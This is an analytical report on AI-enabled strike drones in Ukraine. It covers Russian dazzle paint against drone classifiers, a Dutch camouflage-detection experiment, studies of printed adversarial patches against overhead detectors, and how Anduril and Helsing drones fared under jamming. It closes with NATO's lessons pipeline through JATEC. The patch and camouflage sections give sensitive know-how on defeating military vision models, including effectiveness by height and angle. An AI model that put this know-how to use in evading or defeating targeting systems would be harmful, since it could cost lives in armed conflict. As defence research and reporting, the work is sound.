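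Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, expects the paint to have some effect. He told RFE/RL that it pushes trucks "out of distribution", so that they no longer resemble the classifier's training images. De Cubber agrees, provided the patterns aren't in the drone's database. He adds that developers can't simply make a model more tolerant of odd-looking vehicles, because a detector trained on military buses should not classify school buses as military. They therefore keep the category narrow, which makes it easier to paint a vehicle so that the detector misses it.

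On 3 June, Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, dismissed the idea that zebra-style paint protects Russian vehicles. In UNITED24 Media's *Russia's "Zebra" Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026), he promises to hit "zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as". He gave no figures, and he would have good reason to discourage the practice even if it worked.

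Russian doubts about the paint carry a little more weight because the doubters presumably want it to work. Charter 97 quotes three pro-war Russian commentators. The channel Military Informant thought the paint was unlikely to affect current algorithms but said this could only be settled in practice. The blogger Kirill Fedorov pointed out that the paint is useless if a person is flying the drone. The channel Two Majors mocked the idea and reported that the chatbots Perplexity, Gemini and Grok had all recognised both a striped truck and its camouflage.

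The chatbot test is limited evidence of how a drone's software would perform. The chatbots run in data centres, were trained on huge general image collections that almost certainly include many zebras, and had time to examine a photograph. A drone carries a far smaller model that must interpret a moving, sometimes blurred picture in a fraction of a second. Two Majors argued that the Hornet's simpler software would cope as well, but offered no test of it.

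Humphreys and Kolesnyk may both be right, because Humphreys is describing a classifier's performance and Kolesnyk is describing whether his regiment can destroy the truck. Humphreys adds that a person can easily see through the disguise, and the regiment probably can destroy the truck if a pilot is watching the video. Newdick reasons that the paint is meant to help during the autonomous search, before anyone has selected a target. Once an operator has marked the truck, bold stripes may even be easier for a basic pixel tracker to follow than dull green.

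There is no public count of drones that failed to recognise or lock onto a striped truck, and one would be difficult to compile. A drone that fails to recognise a truck leaves no damage to record, and the driver doesn't learn why it flew past. Ukrainian units may have the video, but publishing it would show Russia which patterns work. Even a large amount of footage of burning striped trucks would show only that the paint doesn't always protect them.

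The second, swirling pattern probably came from Russian units trying different ideas at once. Both designs were already circulating by 1 June, two days after the first report, which is too soon for Russia to have seen a retrained Ukrainian model and responded to it. Humphreys does predict a cycle in which Ukraine retrains its software on thousands of images of painted trucks and Russia then changes the paint, and RFE/RL suggests that the swirling design may be a sign that this has begun. A spokesman for Brave1, Ukraine's defence-innovation programme, said that Russia keeps testing new camouflage and that Ukraine keeps adapting, but he would not discuss specifics.

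### How much accuracy a detector loses under camouflage

Laboratory work can measure the effect, though not yet for striped trucks. In the most useful experiment, Stein, Eker and colleagues at the Dutch research institute TNO tested a detector trained only on uncovered military vehicles on images of camouflaged ones (*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, 2026).

The researchers took MM GroundingDINO, a detector already trained on large general image collections, and trained it further on 360 photographs of uncovered vehicles, 24 for each of 15 types. They then tested it on 303 photographs of real camouflaged vehicles from public websites. These showed only seven of the 15 types, because pictures of the others were too scarce. The vehicles were hidden under foliage in 93 of the images, netting in 141, and multi-spectral covers, which are designed to hide a vehicle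 from several kinds of sensor, in 69. For comparison, the researchers used 190 photographs of the same seven types without camouflage.

The detector's performance was measured by mean average precision (mAP). A detector draws a box around each object it finds, labels the object and assigns a confidence score. A detection counts as correct if the label is right and the box sufficiently overlaps one that marks the object's true position. Overlap is usually measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If one of two identical boxes is shifted sideways by a fifth of its width, they share 0.8 of a box's area and together cover 1.2 times that area, so their overlap is 0.67.

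For each vehicle type, the scorer gradually lowers the confidence threshold. A lower threshold lets the detector find more of the real vehicles but usually brings more false alarms. Average precision summarises that trade-off, and mAP is its mean across all vehicle types. The TNO researchers also averaged over overlap requirements from 0.50 to 0.95, so poorly fitted boxes lower the score even when the label is right. An mAP of 57 therefore doesn't mean that the detector found 57% of the vehicles.

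The detector scored 86.6 on uncovered vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones, a loss of 29.8 points, or about a third. The researchers trained each version three times from different random starting points, and the scores varied by only two or three points, so chance in the training can't explain a drop this large.

They then tried to repair the detector without collecting new photographs of camouflaged vehicles. Two image-editing models, Qwen and Flux, added artificial camouflage to the training pictures, producing 1,080 edited images, three for every original. The detector performed best when a quarter of its training images were edited and the rest were original photographs, repeated as needed. As a crude comparison, the researchers also drew black bars across the vehicles. In another version, they first showed Qwen a few images of real camouflaged vehicles so it could learn what to imitate.

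| Training images | Uncovered vehicles | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs only | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| With black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| With camouflage by Flux | 87.3 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| With camouflage by Qwen | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| With camouflage by Qwen after extra training | 86.1 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |

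Training on Qwen's artificial camouflage raised the score to 69.9, recovering 44% of the loss, without lowering accuracy on uncovered vehicles. Training with black bars, which look nothing like branches or nets, produced nearly half of that gain. Much of the loss apparently occurred because the detector's earlier training had included few partly hidden vehicles, so almost any training on partial views helped.

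Multi-spectral covers had a smaller effect, lowering the original detector's score by about 11 points. Stein and colleagues attribute this to the covers changing a vehicle's surface while leaving its shape mostly intact. Part of the difference may come from the choice of vehicles, since the multi-spectral test included only four types and left out both self-propelled howitzers, the M109 and the PzH 2000, which are easy to confuse with each other. Artificial camouflage from an editor with no information about what these covers look like did not help and may have done some harm. When Qwen was trained on 14 pairs of images and its edited pictures made up half of the detector's training set, the multi-spectral score rose to 79.8, but the overall score on camouflaged vehicles fell to 64.9.

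Humphreys, who predicted that any one paint scheme would have a short life, assumed that developers would have to retrain the classifier on thousands of images of painted vehicles. Stein and colleagues made about a thousand artificial images from 360 photographs, using a single graphics card. If the same method works for stripes, a Ukrainian developer could start work from the first few pictures on social media, or invent likely patterns in advance. The life of a paint scheme might then depend more on how quickly crews can install new software than on how long it takes to collect images. Retraining would probably still restore only part of the classifier's performance, as in the Dutch experiment.

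Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace-research organisation Project Ploughshares, warns in the Modern Ghana article that a system retrained too aggressively on one pattern may start to flag similar shapes elsewhere, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle. The TNO experiment didn't measure this risk, because its test images all showed military vehicles. Newdick, however, argues that Ukraine could train drones to look for the stripes, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like a striped truck.

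### Applying the Dutch result to a drone

A drone over Ukraine would not necessarily suffer the same 30-point loss. The test photographs were mostly ground-level close-ups in which the vehicle remained clearly visible, so the detector seldom had difficulty finding it. The difficulty was mainly in identifying its type, and six of the seven types have a similar arrangement of turret, barrel, hull and tracks. If the detector called an M109 a PzH 2000, its score fell, but a strike drone that made the same mistake would still hit a howitzer. The Dutch figure may therefore overstate the harm to a drone that only has to tell military vehicles from everything else.

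Other differences could make camouflage more effective in the field than in the experiment. From a drone, a vehicle may occupy only a few dozen pixels, so nets and branches that obscure its type in a close-up could hide it altogether. The detector in the experiment also had the advantage of a sharp photograph. However, Ukrainian developers can train on far more than 360 images, many of them taken from drones.

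A drone's camera also captures a vehicle in many frames, which gives the model more than one chance to recognise it. If a model recognised a vehicle in only 30% of frames, and its errors in different frames were independent, it would recognise the vehicle at least once in ten frames 97% of the time. Real errors are correlated, because the paint and the viewing angle hardly change from one frame to the next. The true chance would be between 30% and 97%, and only a test on continuous video could narrow that range.

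Stein and colleagues acknowledge several further limits. They used a single detector, and others may respond differently. The camouflaged test set was small and uneven. They also chose the best version of each detector by its performance on uncovered vehicles, so other versions may have been more accurate on camouflaged ones. They didn't test dazzle paint, so the experiment can't show how much it would reduce accuracy. Dazzle paint leaves a truck's outline intact, as multi-spectral covers mostly do, so a smaller loss than the one from foliage seems plausible, but the stripes also add strong false edges.

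### Why printed patterns weaken outside the simulation

Russian truck crews appear to have painted their stripes by eye. Researchers have also studied adversarial patterns, which a computer designs to make a particular model fail. These patterns can seem highly effective in simulation, where the computer pastes them directly into an image. Two studies from 2026 examine how much of that effect remains when the patterns are printed and viewed by an overhead camera.

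*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compared two ways of deceiving YOLOv3, a detector from 2018: a pattern on a car's roof and strips placed on the ground around the car. In simulation, the strips reduced the detector's confidence that a vehicle was present by 85.5% on average, and the roof pattern reduced it by 72.6%. With printed patterns and real cars, the roof pattern was more effective. On a side street filmed from about 40 metres up, it reduced confidence by 66 to 80%, while the strips reduced it by 57% in one case and 25% in another.

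Woo and Lee suggest that the roof pattern holds up better because it moves with the car and stays visible. The strips work by changing the surroundings, and small errors in their position can spoil the effect. But even the roof pattern was unreliable: in drone footage of a car park from about 60 metres, it reduced the detector's confidence to between 21 and 75% of normal, depending on the vehicle and the light. If the detector normally reported a car with a confidence of 0.9 and ignored anything below 0.5, it would miss the car at 21% of normal confidence but still detect it at 75%.

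In simulation, the detector's mAP fell from 56.2 with no pattern on the roof to 20.0 with a random pattern and 6.0 with the calculated one, so a random pattern alone accounted for 36 of the 50 points lost. Woo and Lee conclude that the calculated pattern was mainly responsible, which their confidence measure supports better than mAP does. Simulated weather, with no pattern present, cut mAP from 56.2 to 34.2. That drop is larger than the 14 points separating the calculated pattern from the random one, so an opponent may gain more by choosing a foggy day than by optimizing the pattern.

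Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, more carefully separated the effect of a calculated pattern from that of an ordinary decal. They used only patterns that a real printer could reproduce and that would fit on a vehicle, then subtracted the failures caused by an ordinary decal of the same size. Across four detectors in a simulated city, the calculated patterns hid at most 2.6 percentage points more vehicles than the ordinary decal did, even when the attacker knew a detector's inner workings completely. An army attacking an enemy's drone would first have to obtain the model or guess how it behaves.

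The patterns worked better against some segmentation models, which label every pixel in an image instead of drawing boxes. The extra failure rate was 60 percentage points for the worst-affected model and about 1 for another. A tester who knows only that a drone "uses computer vision" can't tell which result applies.

The effect weakened sharply as the camera moved farther away or viewed the pattern more obliquely. Against one segmentation model, with the camera looking almost straight down, the pattern succeeded in 69% of cases from a height of 19 to 30 metres and in under 4% from above 50 metres. Across all heights, it succeeded 29% of the time when the camera was within 10 degrees of vertical and never when the angle exceeded 60 degrees. The camera on a drone approaching a truck in a shallow dive would view the roof at a similarly oblique angle.

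The loss with height occurs mainly because a camera can't record detail smaller than its pixels. With the camera that Shrestha and colleagues simulated, one pixel covers about 0.42 metres at a distance of 300 metres, so a decal two metres across spans fewer than five pixels. At 1 km, the average distance at which CSIS's interviewees said their software could recognise targets, the decal spans between one and two pixels. A zoom lens would recover some of the detail. A painted stripe half a metre wide would also be barely visible to this camera at 300 metres, and at 1 km the whole pattern would blur together, making the truck look paler. But paint covers every side of the vehicle, so its effect depends less on the viewing angle.

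The researchers also explain why published pictures of such attacks can look dramatic. When they tailored a pattern to a single image and ignored the limits of printing, it erased 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area it covered. When one printable pattern had to work for many vehicles and views, the figure was 3%. A crew needs the second kind because it can't choose when or from what angle a drone will view it.

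The physical test used printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles, each photographed with and without the decal. None of the 21 photo pairs that matched the simulated range of heights showed a successful attack. The only success in the session came from a closer shot outside that range.

Zero successes in 21 attempts doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If the rate were p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent attempts would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound of

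p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which for 21 attempts is 13.3%. The simulation had predicted 12.1%, just inside the bound, so the experiment did not establish that printing weakens the pattern. Even 13.3% may be too low, since the photographs came from only seven separate poses under different lighting. If each pose counted as one attempt, the bound would be about 35%. To show with the same confidence that an attack works less than 1% of the time, a tester would need about 300 independent attempts without a success.

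Shrestha and colleagues state that their bound does not apply to full-size vehicles outdoors. They add that earlier researchers, including Woo and Lee, also found weaker effects in the physical world. But Woo and Lee credit their table of physical results to a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, which Shrestha's team cites separately as evidence that such attacks transfer to real scenes. The two citations therefore rest largely on the same measurements and should not count as independent evidence. Those measurements suggest that a printed pattern can considerably lower a detector's confidence at 40 to 60 metres, at least when the detector is old and the attacker knows it well. There is much less reason to think that a pattern would protect a truck from a modern drone several hundred metres away.

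### Thermal cameras and human operators

An ordinary camera records reflected light, so paint changes its picture directly. A long-wave thermal camera mostly records heat that surfaces give off. A running engine, a hot exhaust and warm tyres stand out whatever their colour. Marijan says that Ukrainian drones reportedly combine ordinary and thermal cameras, and that dazzle paint would offer very little protection if the thermal one does most of the detecting. Newdick adds that infrared sensors may be unaffected by the patterns, especially at longer wavelengths. (At the shortest infrared wavelengths a camera still sees mainly reflected light.)

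Paint could still produce a faint pattern in a thermal image because dark stripes warm up more than white ones in sunlight, though the engine would show up more brightly. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, told France 24 that the outcome also depends on whether crews combine the paint with thermal camouflage or whether the paint itself reduces heat emissions. The way the software combines the ordinary and thermal cameras matters too. If it requires a detection from both, fooling the ordinary camera is enough to hide the vehicle. If a detection from either is sufficient, the crew has to fool both, but a decoy that fools only one may attract an attack.

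Similar methods could in principle deceive interceptor drones that home in on their targets by camera. An aircraft is harder to disguise than a truck, however, because its engine is hot and it usually appears against open sky, which gives paint little to blend into. Glare, cloud or a decoy that produces its own heat might disrupt homing more than paint would. These points are inferred from how the sensors work, and neither the Dutch experiment nor the two studies of printed patterns tested them.

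A human operator is a better check on some errors than on others. Brave1's spokesman told RFE/RL that a person always authorises a strike. The same article says that the Hornet reportedly uses a "choose-and-forget" sequence, in which the operator selects a specific object, possibly one the software has flagged, and the drone then attacks it. These accounts suggest that someone approves the target before a Hornet dives, but they rest on one official's assurance and an unsourced description. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from Humphreys's own Radionavigation Lab at UT Austin, also states that remote operators still fly battlefield drones.

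An attentive operator has a chance to reject a civilian bus or a painted outline that the software flags, but if the software overlooks a striped truck, the operator may have nothing to approve or reject. An operator watching the raw video will probably notice the truck anyway, since the stripes make it more conspicuous to a person, but one who is supervising several drones and waiting for their alerts may not. RFE/RL notes that the Hornet's design could allow this kind of supervision, so the paint may become more useful as each operator takes on more drones.

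The check also depends on the video link. If a jammer cuts the link before the operator has selected a target, the drone must either abort or rely on its own recognition, in which case the stripes need to fool only the software. A drone could therefore pass separate jamming and camouflage tests but fail when it faces both together.

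## How have Western AI-enabled drones performed under Russian jamming?

Several Western companies advertised that onboard software would keep their drones working under jamming, and some of those drones have flown in Ukraine. The fullest public accounts concern the German company Helsing and the American company Anduril. Helsing makes the HX-2 attack drone. Anduril makes the Ghost reconnaissance drone and the Altius, which can carry cameras or explosives. Ukraine's armed forces treat weapon performance as a state secret, so most figures come from leaked documents, unnamed sources or the manufacturers.

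Companies did not always make clear how well their drones would resist jamming. In its German launch release, Helsing (2024) described the HX-2 as resistant to electronic warfare, but it told Janes that AI made the drone "immune". Janes took this to mean that the HX-2 could still search for, identify and attack a target after losing its link. By July 2025, according to the Odessa Journal, the company was describing only autonomous terminal guidance, which takes over once the operator has given the strike command. The drone would need its link until then, so it could not be immune to jamming.

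### Ghost and Altius

Anduril sent about 40 Ghost drones to Ukraine early in the war, according to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*, as summarised by DroneXL (2025). Four unnamed people told Reuters that the first model struggled against Russian electronic warfare. One person with direct knowledge said the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite navigation jamming could derail a flight plan. Anduril's spokesperson, Shannon Prior, replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming from the start.

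The Altius followed in 2023, when Anduril sent about 100, according to two unnamed sources. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, stopped using them in 2024 because they kept losing their links and missing targets, according to Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Anduril maintains that its drones hit a significant number of Russian targets. Its founder, Palmer Luckey, put the damage at hundreds of millions of dollars, but that figure can't show how reliable the drones were without the number launched.

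The Ukrainian navy seems happier than the SBU with its Altius drones. In March 2025 Britain announced a £30 million contract to supply more of them for use in the Black Sea, and its defence ministry told Reuters that the navy had expressed satisfaction with them. The SBU and the navy could both be right, because they received their drones about two years apart and jammers are probably sparser over open water than along the front line.

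Anduril's drones have also crashed where there was no Russian jamming. In November 2025 an Altius nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and a second spiralled down in a separate test. In January 2025 a Ghost X, an improved version of the Ghost, spun out of control during a US Army exercise at Hohenfels in Germany. Anduril blamed a rotor and said it had fixed the problem. Prior called the incidents isolated examples across hundreds of tests. Reuters could not determine how many Altius flights had failed, so these crashes can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

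Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* quotes a longer reply in which Anduril conceded that the Altius and Ghost-X had both struggled in Ukraine early in the war. The company added that electronic warfare had left many drones with hit rates of only 10 to 15%. This is close to the 10 to 20% that CSIS reported for strikes without autonomous navigation, but Anduril's figure is for drones in general, not the Altius specifically.

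The complaints about Ghost and Altius in Ukraine concern radio links, satellite navigation and missed targets. No one has publicly said that a trained model misidentified something. These cases are therefore useful evidence of how jamming affects Western drones, but poor evidence about machine vision.

### The HX-2's first front-line tests

Helsing's drones provide more direct evidence about AI, although some of the early ones apparently lacked it. Under a 2024 deal, the company was to supply 4,000 HF-1s, which it built with a Ukrainian manufacturer. In January 2026, Bloomberg reported on a German defence ministry presentation from November 2025. According to the Kyiv Post's summary, the presentation stated that only 25% of Helsing's later model, the HX-2, launched in front-line tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment. The Kyiv Post does not say how many were tested, so 25% could mean two drones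 out of eight or 50 out of 200.

Three of Bloomberg's unnamed sources blamed mechanical problems with the catapult, according to Militarnyi's *WELT*. UNN's *Ukraine postpones new Helsing drone orders due to testing issues* reports that three people complained instead that jamming cut the operators' links.

The presentation also reported that both models lacked AI components for terminal guidance, midcourse guidance and visual target acquisition. If the drones in the tests lacked terminal guidance, the army had not received the advertised product, and the losses would not show whether Helsing's software can withstand jamming. An acquisition test should catch such a discrepancy before jamming begins.

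Helsing (2026) called the reporting misleading in a statement on 19 January. It said that the unit that tested the HX-2 had asked for over 1,000 more, that Ukraine had approved the drone for front-line use, and that military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya had produced hit rates at or very close to 100%. The German ministry said its management had neither reviewed nor approved the presentation.

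In a second leak, the German newspaper WELT obtained a Ukrainian document, submitted to the German ministry, according to which the HX-2 hit its target in five of 14 cases. Summaries of WELT's reporting disagree about why it did not hit more often. Militarnyi writes that the causes were mostly unrelated to Russian air defences, and lists unstable video, limited target acquisition and a rigid touch control that forced operators into risky manoeuvres. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* attributes the result to Russian jamming, but also mentions a fixed camera without zoom, which made operators fly dangerously close to identify targets.

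These explanations are compatible. Suppose a camera with three-times zoom could identify a truck from 1.5 km away. Without the zoom, the drone would have to fly within 500 metres to see the same detail, where it would receive nine times as much power from a jammer beside the truck. A tester might record the loss as "jamming" even though a better lens would have prevented it. Defence officials and company representatives replied that the figures described an earlier configuration of the drone.

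A reporter from the German broadcaster DW later watched a crew try to use the drone near Pokrovsk, as described in *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026). The motor failed to start on the first attempt, and the drone had trouble connecting to its ground station. After takeoff, clouds moved in despite a good forecast, the pilot struggled to navigate, and the crew aborted the flight. None of these problems involved the enemy. On its next mission, without the reporter present, the crew hit a truck and showed DW the video.

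The crew's commander, who uses the call sign Black, said the HX-2 can identify targets by itself but cannot tell whether one has already been destroyed. Once the pilot confirms a target, the drone flies on autonomously. He also said the drone was vulnerable to electronic warfare, "like most drones" in DW's paraphrase. Helsing had called it immune about 18 months earlier. His unit knew of further shortcomings that it did not want to make public.

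### Why the HX-2's scores range from 36% to 100%

In December 2025, before the leaks, General Carsten Breuer, the head of Germany's armed forces, said the HX-2 had a more than 90% probability of destroying targets in recent tests, UNITED24 Media reported. He gave the same figure for the Virtus, a rival attack drone made by the German company Stark. His ministry had produced a presentation about failed launches a few weeks earlier.

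Later results were more favourable. DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine* describes a Ukrainian state-media film in which soldiers of the 59th Brigade estimate that about 80% of launched drones hit their targets. In spring 2026 the US Army tried the HX-2 at Project Flytrap, a counter-drone exercise in Lithuania. The news site Axios counted 15 successful engagements and two near-misses from 17 drones, as cited by Litnarovych (2026) in *Ukraine-Proven Helsing HX-2 Drone Gets US Army Trial Run in Lithuania*. Rozouvan (2026) writes in *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* that Helsing reported a perfect score that autumn from three weeks of European Defence Agency trials in Portugal.

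| Where | Reported result | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| German tests, 2025 | Over 90% | General Breuer |
| Tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya, by January 2026 | At or close to 100% | Helsing |
| Ukrainian front, 14th Regiment | 25% able to launch | German ministry presentation, leaked |
| Ukrainian front | 5 hits in 14 cases | Ukrainian document, leaked |
| Ukrainian front, 59th Brigade | About 80% of launched drones hit | Soldiers' estimate in a state-media film |
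| Lithuania, April–May 2026 | 15 successes from 17 drones | Axios |
| Portugal, September–October 2026 | 100%, number of flights not given | Helsing |

These percentages don't all measure the same thing. The 59th Brigade's estimate leaves out drones that never took off, and CSIS's 70–80% may similarly leave out drones that never locked on. The 25% and the 80% come from different units, so multiplying them wouldn't give the HX-2's true rate. The 14 cases in the Ukrainian document may or may not include failed launches.

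Both samples are also small. If they were random samples of flights, the 95% confidence interval for the true hit rate would be about 13% to 65% for the 14 cases and about 64% to 99% for the 17 drones in Lithuania. Chance alone would produce such a large difference between the two hit rates less than 1% of the time, so luck probably doesn't explain it. But neither sample was random, and the drones, crews, targets and dates all differed.

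The maker probably gave more support at the exercise than at the front. Alex Miller, the US Army's chief technology officer, said that Helsing came to Lithuania "in force" with hardware and software engineers. The crew near Pokrovsk had a support chat and was waiting for the company's representatives to visit. If engineers can repair a ground-station fault within minutes, a mission may succeed in an exercise where a front-line crew's would have failed.

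RazomUA's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania* describes active electronic warfare during the exercise. Miller said users had told him the HX-2 could find and track targets with its onboard vision and fly even under jamming. According to WELT, one American reconnaissance drone could not work effectively in the interference, so soldiers used the HX-2 to search for targets as well as attack them. This is the best public evidence that the drone can cope with jamming, because a customer's official supports it. However, Litnarovych gives no jammer powers or distances, so the conditions are hard to compare with those near Pokrovsk.

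Helsing describes narrower interference in the Portugal trials. Its representative told Rozouvan that the trials included moving targets and complete denial of satellite navigation, even at the target. If nobody jammed the control link, a drone with excellent visual navigation could pass such a test with an ordinary link.

### Reports of success in Ukraine

In October 2026 an unnamed defence industry source told Rozouvan that Ukrainian forces had flown thousands of HX-2 missions in the past year. The source said users praised the drone for hitting targets near Donetsk city, where Russian jamming of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, kept other drones away. The HX-2 uses its own radio link instead of Starlink, a plausible advantage that does not depend on AI.

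The claim looked better sourced after other outlets repeated it. Rozouvan's source was from industry, but 24 Kanal's *Альтернатива Starlink или маркетинговый ход* (2026) attributes the claim to sources in Ukraine's defence establishment. The article also includes a warning from Defense Express that independent sources can hardly check the information.

The number of missions also seems inconsistent with Helsing's reply to DW, published in July, that the HX-2 had not flown at the front in sufficient numbers for a fundamental assessment. Most of the missions may have come after that reply, and the total may include reconnaissance flights or failed launches. The figure of "thousands" shows that Ukraine uses the drone a good deal, but judging how often it works would require a monthly count of launches and hits.

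Litnarovych also reports on images from Russian sources of debris believed to be from an HX-2, amid accounts of strikes on several sectors of the front. Russians have little reason to advertise a German weapon, so some HX-2s are probably getting through, though the wreckage doesn't indicate how many failed to.

### How much of the failure was due to jamming?

When a drone does well at home and badly in Ukraine, the home trial may have left out interference that the drone met there, which calls for a harder test. The trial may also have been realistic when it took place, but the enemy then changed its jamming, which calls for more frequent testing. Or the drone may have broken down, which calls for better engineering.

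A lack of jamming in trials is the best explanation for the first Ghost drones' problems. Prior's defence was that jamming troubled everyone from the outset, so a later change by Russia is unlikely to have caused them. If the company did misjudge terrain and satellite jamming, as Reuters' source said, trials that combined the two could have exposed the mistake. Nobody has published the conditions of Ghost's pre-2022 trials, so this is an inference.

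The Altius may have lost its links either because it was tested without interference or because Russian jammers changed, as they did quickly between the deliveries in 2023 and the SBU's decision in 2024. To tell which, a tester would need to know whether the first Altius flights worked better than the last.

Many of the HX-2's documented problems were ordinary faults that would also occur on a test range without jamming. These include a catapult that sticks, a motor that won't start, missing software and a camera without zoom, although the lack of zoom also exposed the drone to more jamming. Cloud is harder to classify. The enemy doesn't cause it, but a trial held only in clear weather would miss its effects, just as a trial without jammers would miss a link vulnerable to jamming.

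Helsing points to Russian countermeasures. It told DW that it was adapting the HX-2 to front-line conditions, particularly changing electronic warfare. This explanation is generally credible, given how fast both armies adapt, but the company gave no example of a version that had worked and then stopped working. Calibre Defence's *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and the UK* reported that European forces were still trying the drone in July 2025, and the Odessa Journal reported that Helsing was completing tests with a Ukrainian unit that month. Because the European and Ukrainian tests took place at roughly the same time, differences in location, weather and equipment probably explain more of the gap in the 2025 results than Russian adaptation between the tests.

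### What the makers changed

Anduril substantially redesigned Ghost in response to its problems. According to Janes, the company displayed the Ghost X in London in 2023 as an improved model that could also operate without satellite navigation. It delivered the new model to the front that December. Anduril says the Ghost X met performance standards in Ukraine and in US government electronic-warfare tests, but Chomsky's account of the company's reply includes no scores.

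Anduril also says that one US brigade with the Ghost X performed "300 percent more effectively" against an opposing force than units without it. Because the comparison is with units that lacked the drone, it doesn't show how much the redesign improved the drone's resistance to jamming.

The most direct testimony that Helsing's older drone, the HF-1, improved comes from Oleksandr Karpyuk, a senior sergeant in the unit that DW visited. He said that the drone gave poor results at first, but that the manufacturer responded to feedback and it went on to hit more than 50% of its targets around Pokrovsk. Karpyuk works with the drones and also spoke openly about the HX-2's faults, which makes his account more credible than advertising. But he gave no initial hit rate, and some of the gain may have come from pilots becoming more experienced while engineers improved the drone.

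The HX-2 may have improved in the same way. Helsing says it substantially modernised the drone using combat experience, and the Lithuanian result came after the leaked Ukrainian figures. A convincing comparison would test the old and new versions under the same jamming, with equally trained crews. Without that comparison, the Lithuanian result could reflect an easier exercise rather than a better drone.

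Germany's latest published test leaves out much of what went wrong in Ukraine. The HX-2 and Virtus attack drones passed live-fire trials in November 2026, held partly at the German military's test centre in Meppen, according to *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026). The trials covered the flight from the approach to the target through to the warhead's effect. A catapult fault, a lost ground-station connection or trouble navigating under cloud would normally stop a mission before that stage. The procurement office did not disclose the number of shots or the success rates, and neither drone has completed qualification yet. The German army plans to begin equipping its brigade in Lithuania with the drones in 2027.

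## How does Ukrainian evidence reach NATO's own bodies?

The leaked Ukrainian document on the HX-2 went to one government and concerned one drone. NATO also has a route that should bring Ukrainian experience to all 32 members. It begins when a unit notices, for example, that its drones have started to lose control on a particular radio channel. Ukraine's armed forces collect the observation, and JATEC, the joint NATO–Ukraine centre in Bydgoszcz, analyses it. JATEC then passes it to JALLC, NATO's lessons-learned centre in Lisbon, whose findings help shape the alliance's doctrine, training and plans for new equipment.

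NATO Allied Command Transformation, which oversees both centres, describes the later steps in *Strengthening NATO-Ukraine Cooperation Through Coordinated Learning* (2025). No public case appears to trace a single observation from a Ukrainian unit to a NATO requirement.

Even a finding that gets that far doesn't automatically enter an acquisition test. Tom Goffus, NATO's assistant secretary general for operations, said in Defense One's *NATO has built a cloud for Ukraine’s classified battle data* (2025) that he would prefer member countries to buy the sensors and NATO to integrate the data. Governments also buy most of the weapons, so national test centres largely decide which threats to test them against.

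### JATEC's staff, board and first year

NATO's leaders agreed to create JATEC at their Washington summit in July 2024, and it opened on 17 February 2025. It started with 33 of a planned 74 staff, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO and Ukraine Open the Joint Analysis Training and Education Centre* (2025). The centre reports directly to Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads that command.

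Ukraine isn't a NATO member, so its officers needed a legal basis for working inside NATO's command structure. Ukraine and NATO signed an arrangement for this in July 2025, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Military support and interoperability* (2025). Ukrainian and allied staff have the same rights at the centre, according to the ministry's anniversary review, *The NATO–Ukraine Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre (JATEC)*.

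Nine months after JATEC opened, its first commander, the Polish brigadier general Wojciech Ozga, said in Ukrinform's *JATEC* (2025) that he had a little over 70% of the planned staff. That would be about 52 people if the plan was still 74. He expected the rest to come from Ukraine, so JATEC mainly lacked the people with the most recent experience of the war. About 60% of the staff were military and 40% civilian.

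Goffus chairs a board of senior officials from NATO, Ukraine and Poland that recommends what JATEC should work on. Vandier then decides, and the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main political body, gives final approval. Ukraine can therefore influence which problems JATEC studies, but it can't make NATO or any member government act on the results.

JATEC divides its work into five areas, which it lists in JATEC's *About the Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre*:

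- warfare development
- command, control, communications and computers, together with digitalisation
- the human dimension and education
- total defence, which covers civilian society as well as the armed forces
- transformation and interoperability

None of these is specifically about testing weapons. Jamming and machine vision would fit best under the first two. In June 2026 Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Yevhen Moisiuk, told a meeting of the NATO–Ukraine Council that JATEC's priorities for the year included forecasting enemy actions with AI, a project on electronic warfare, and better navigation systems. *From training to AI*, published by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, reports these priorities but gives no results from any of them.

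In its first year JATEC held about 30 workshops and 160 "internal and external engagements". That is a lot for a small, understaffed centre, but it's a poor measure of influence, because one report that led a test centre to add a new kind of jamming would matter more to testers than dozens of meetings. JATEC also produces studies and recommendations, but its summary of the year doesn't include how many it produced or how many NATO adopted.

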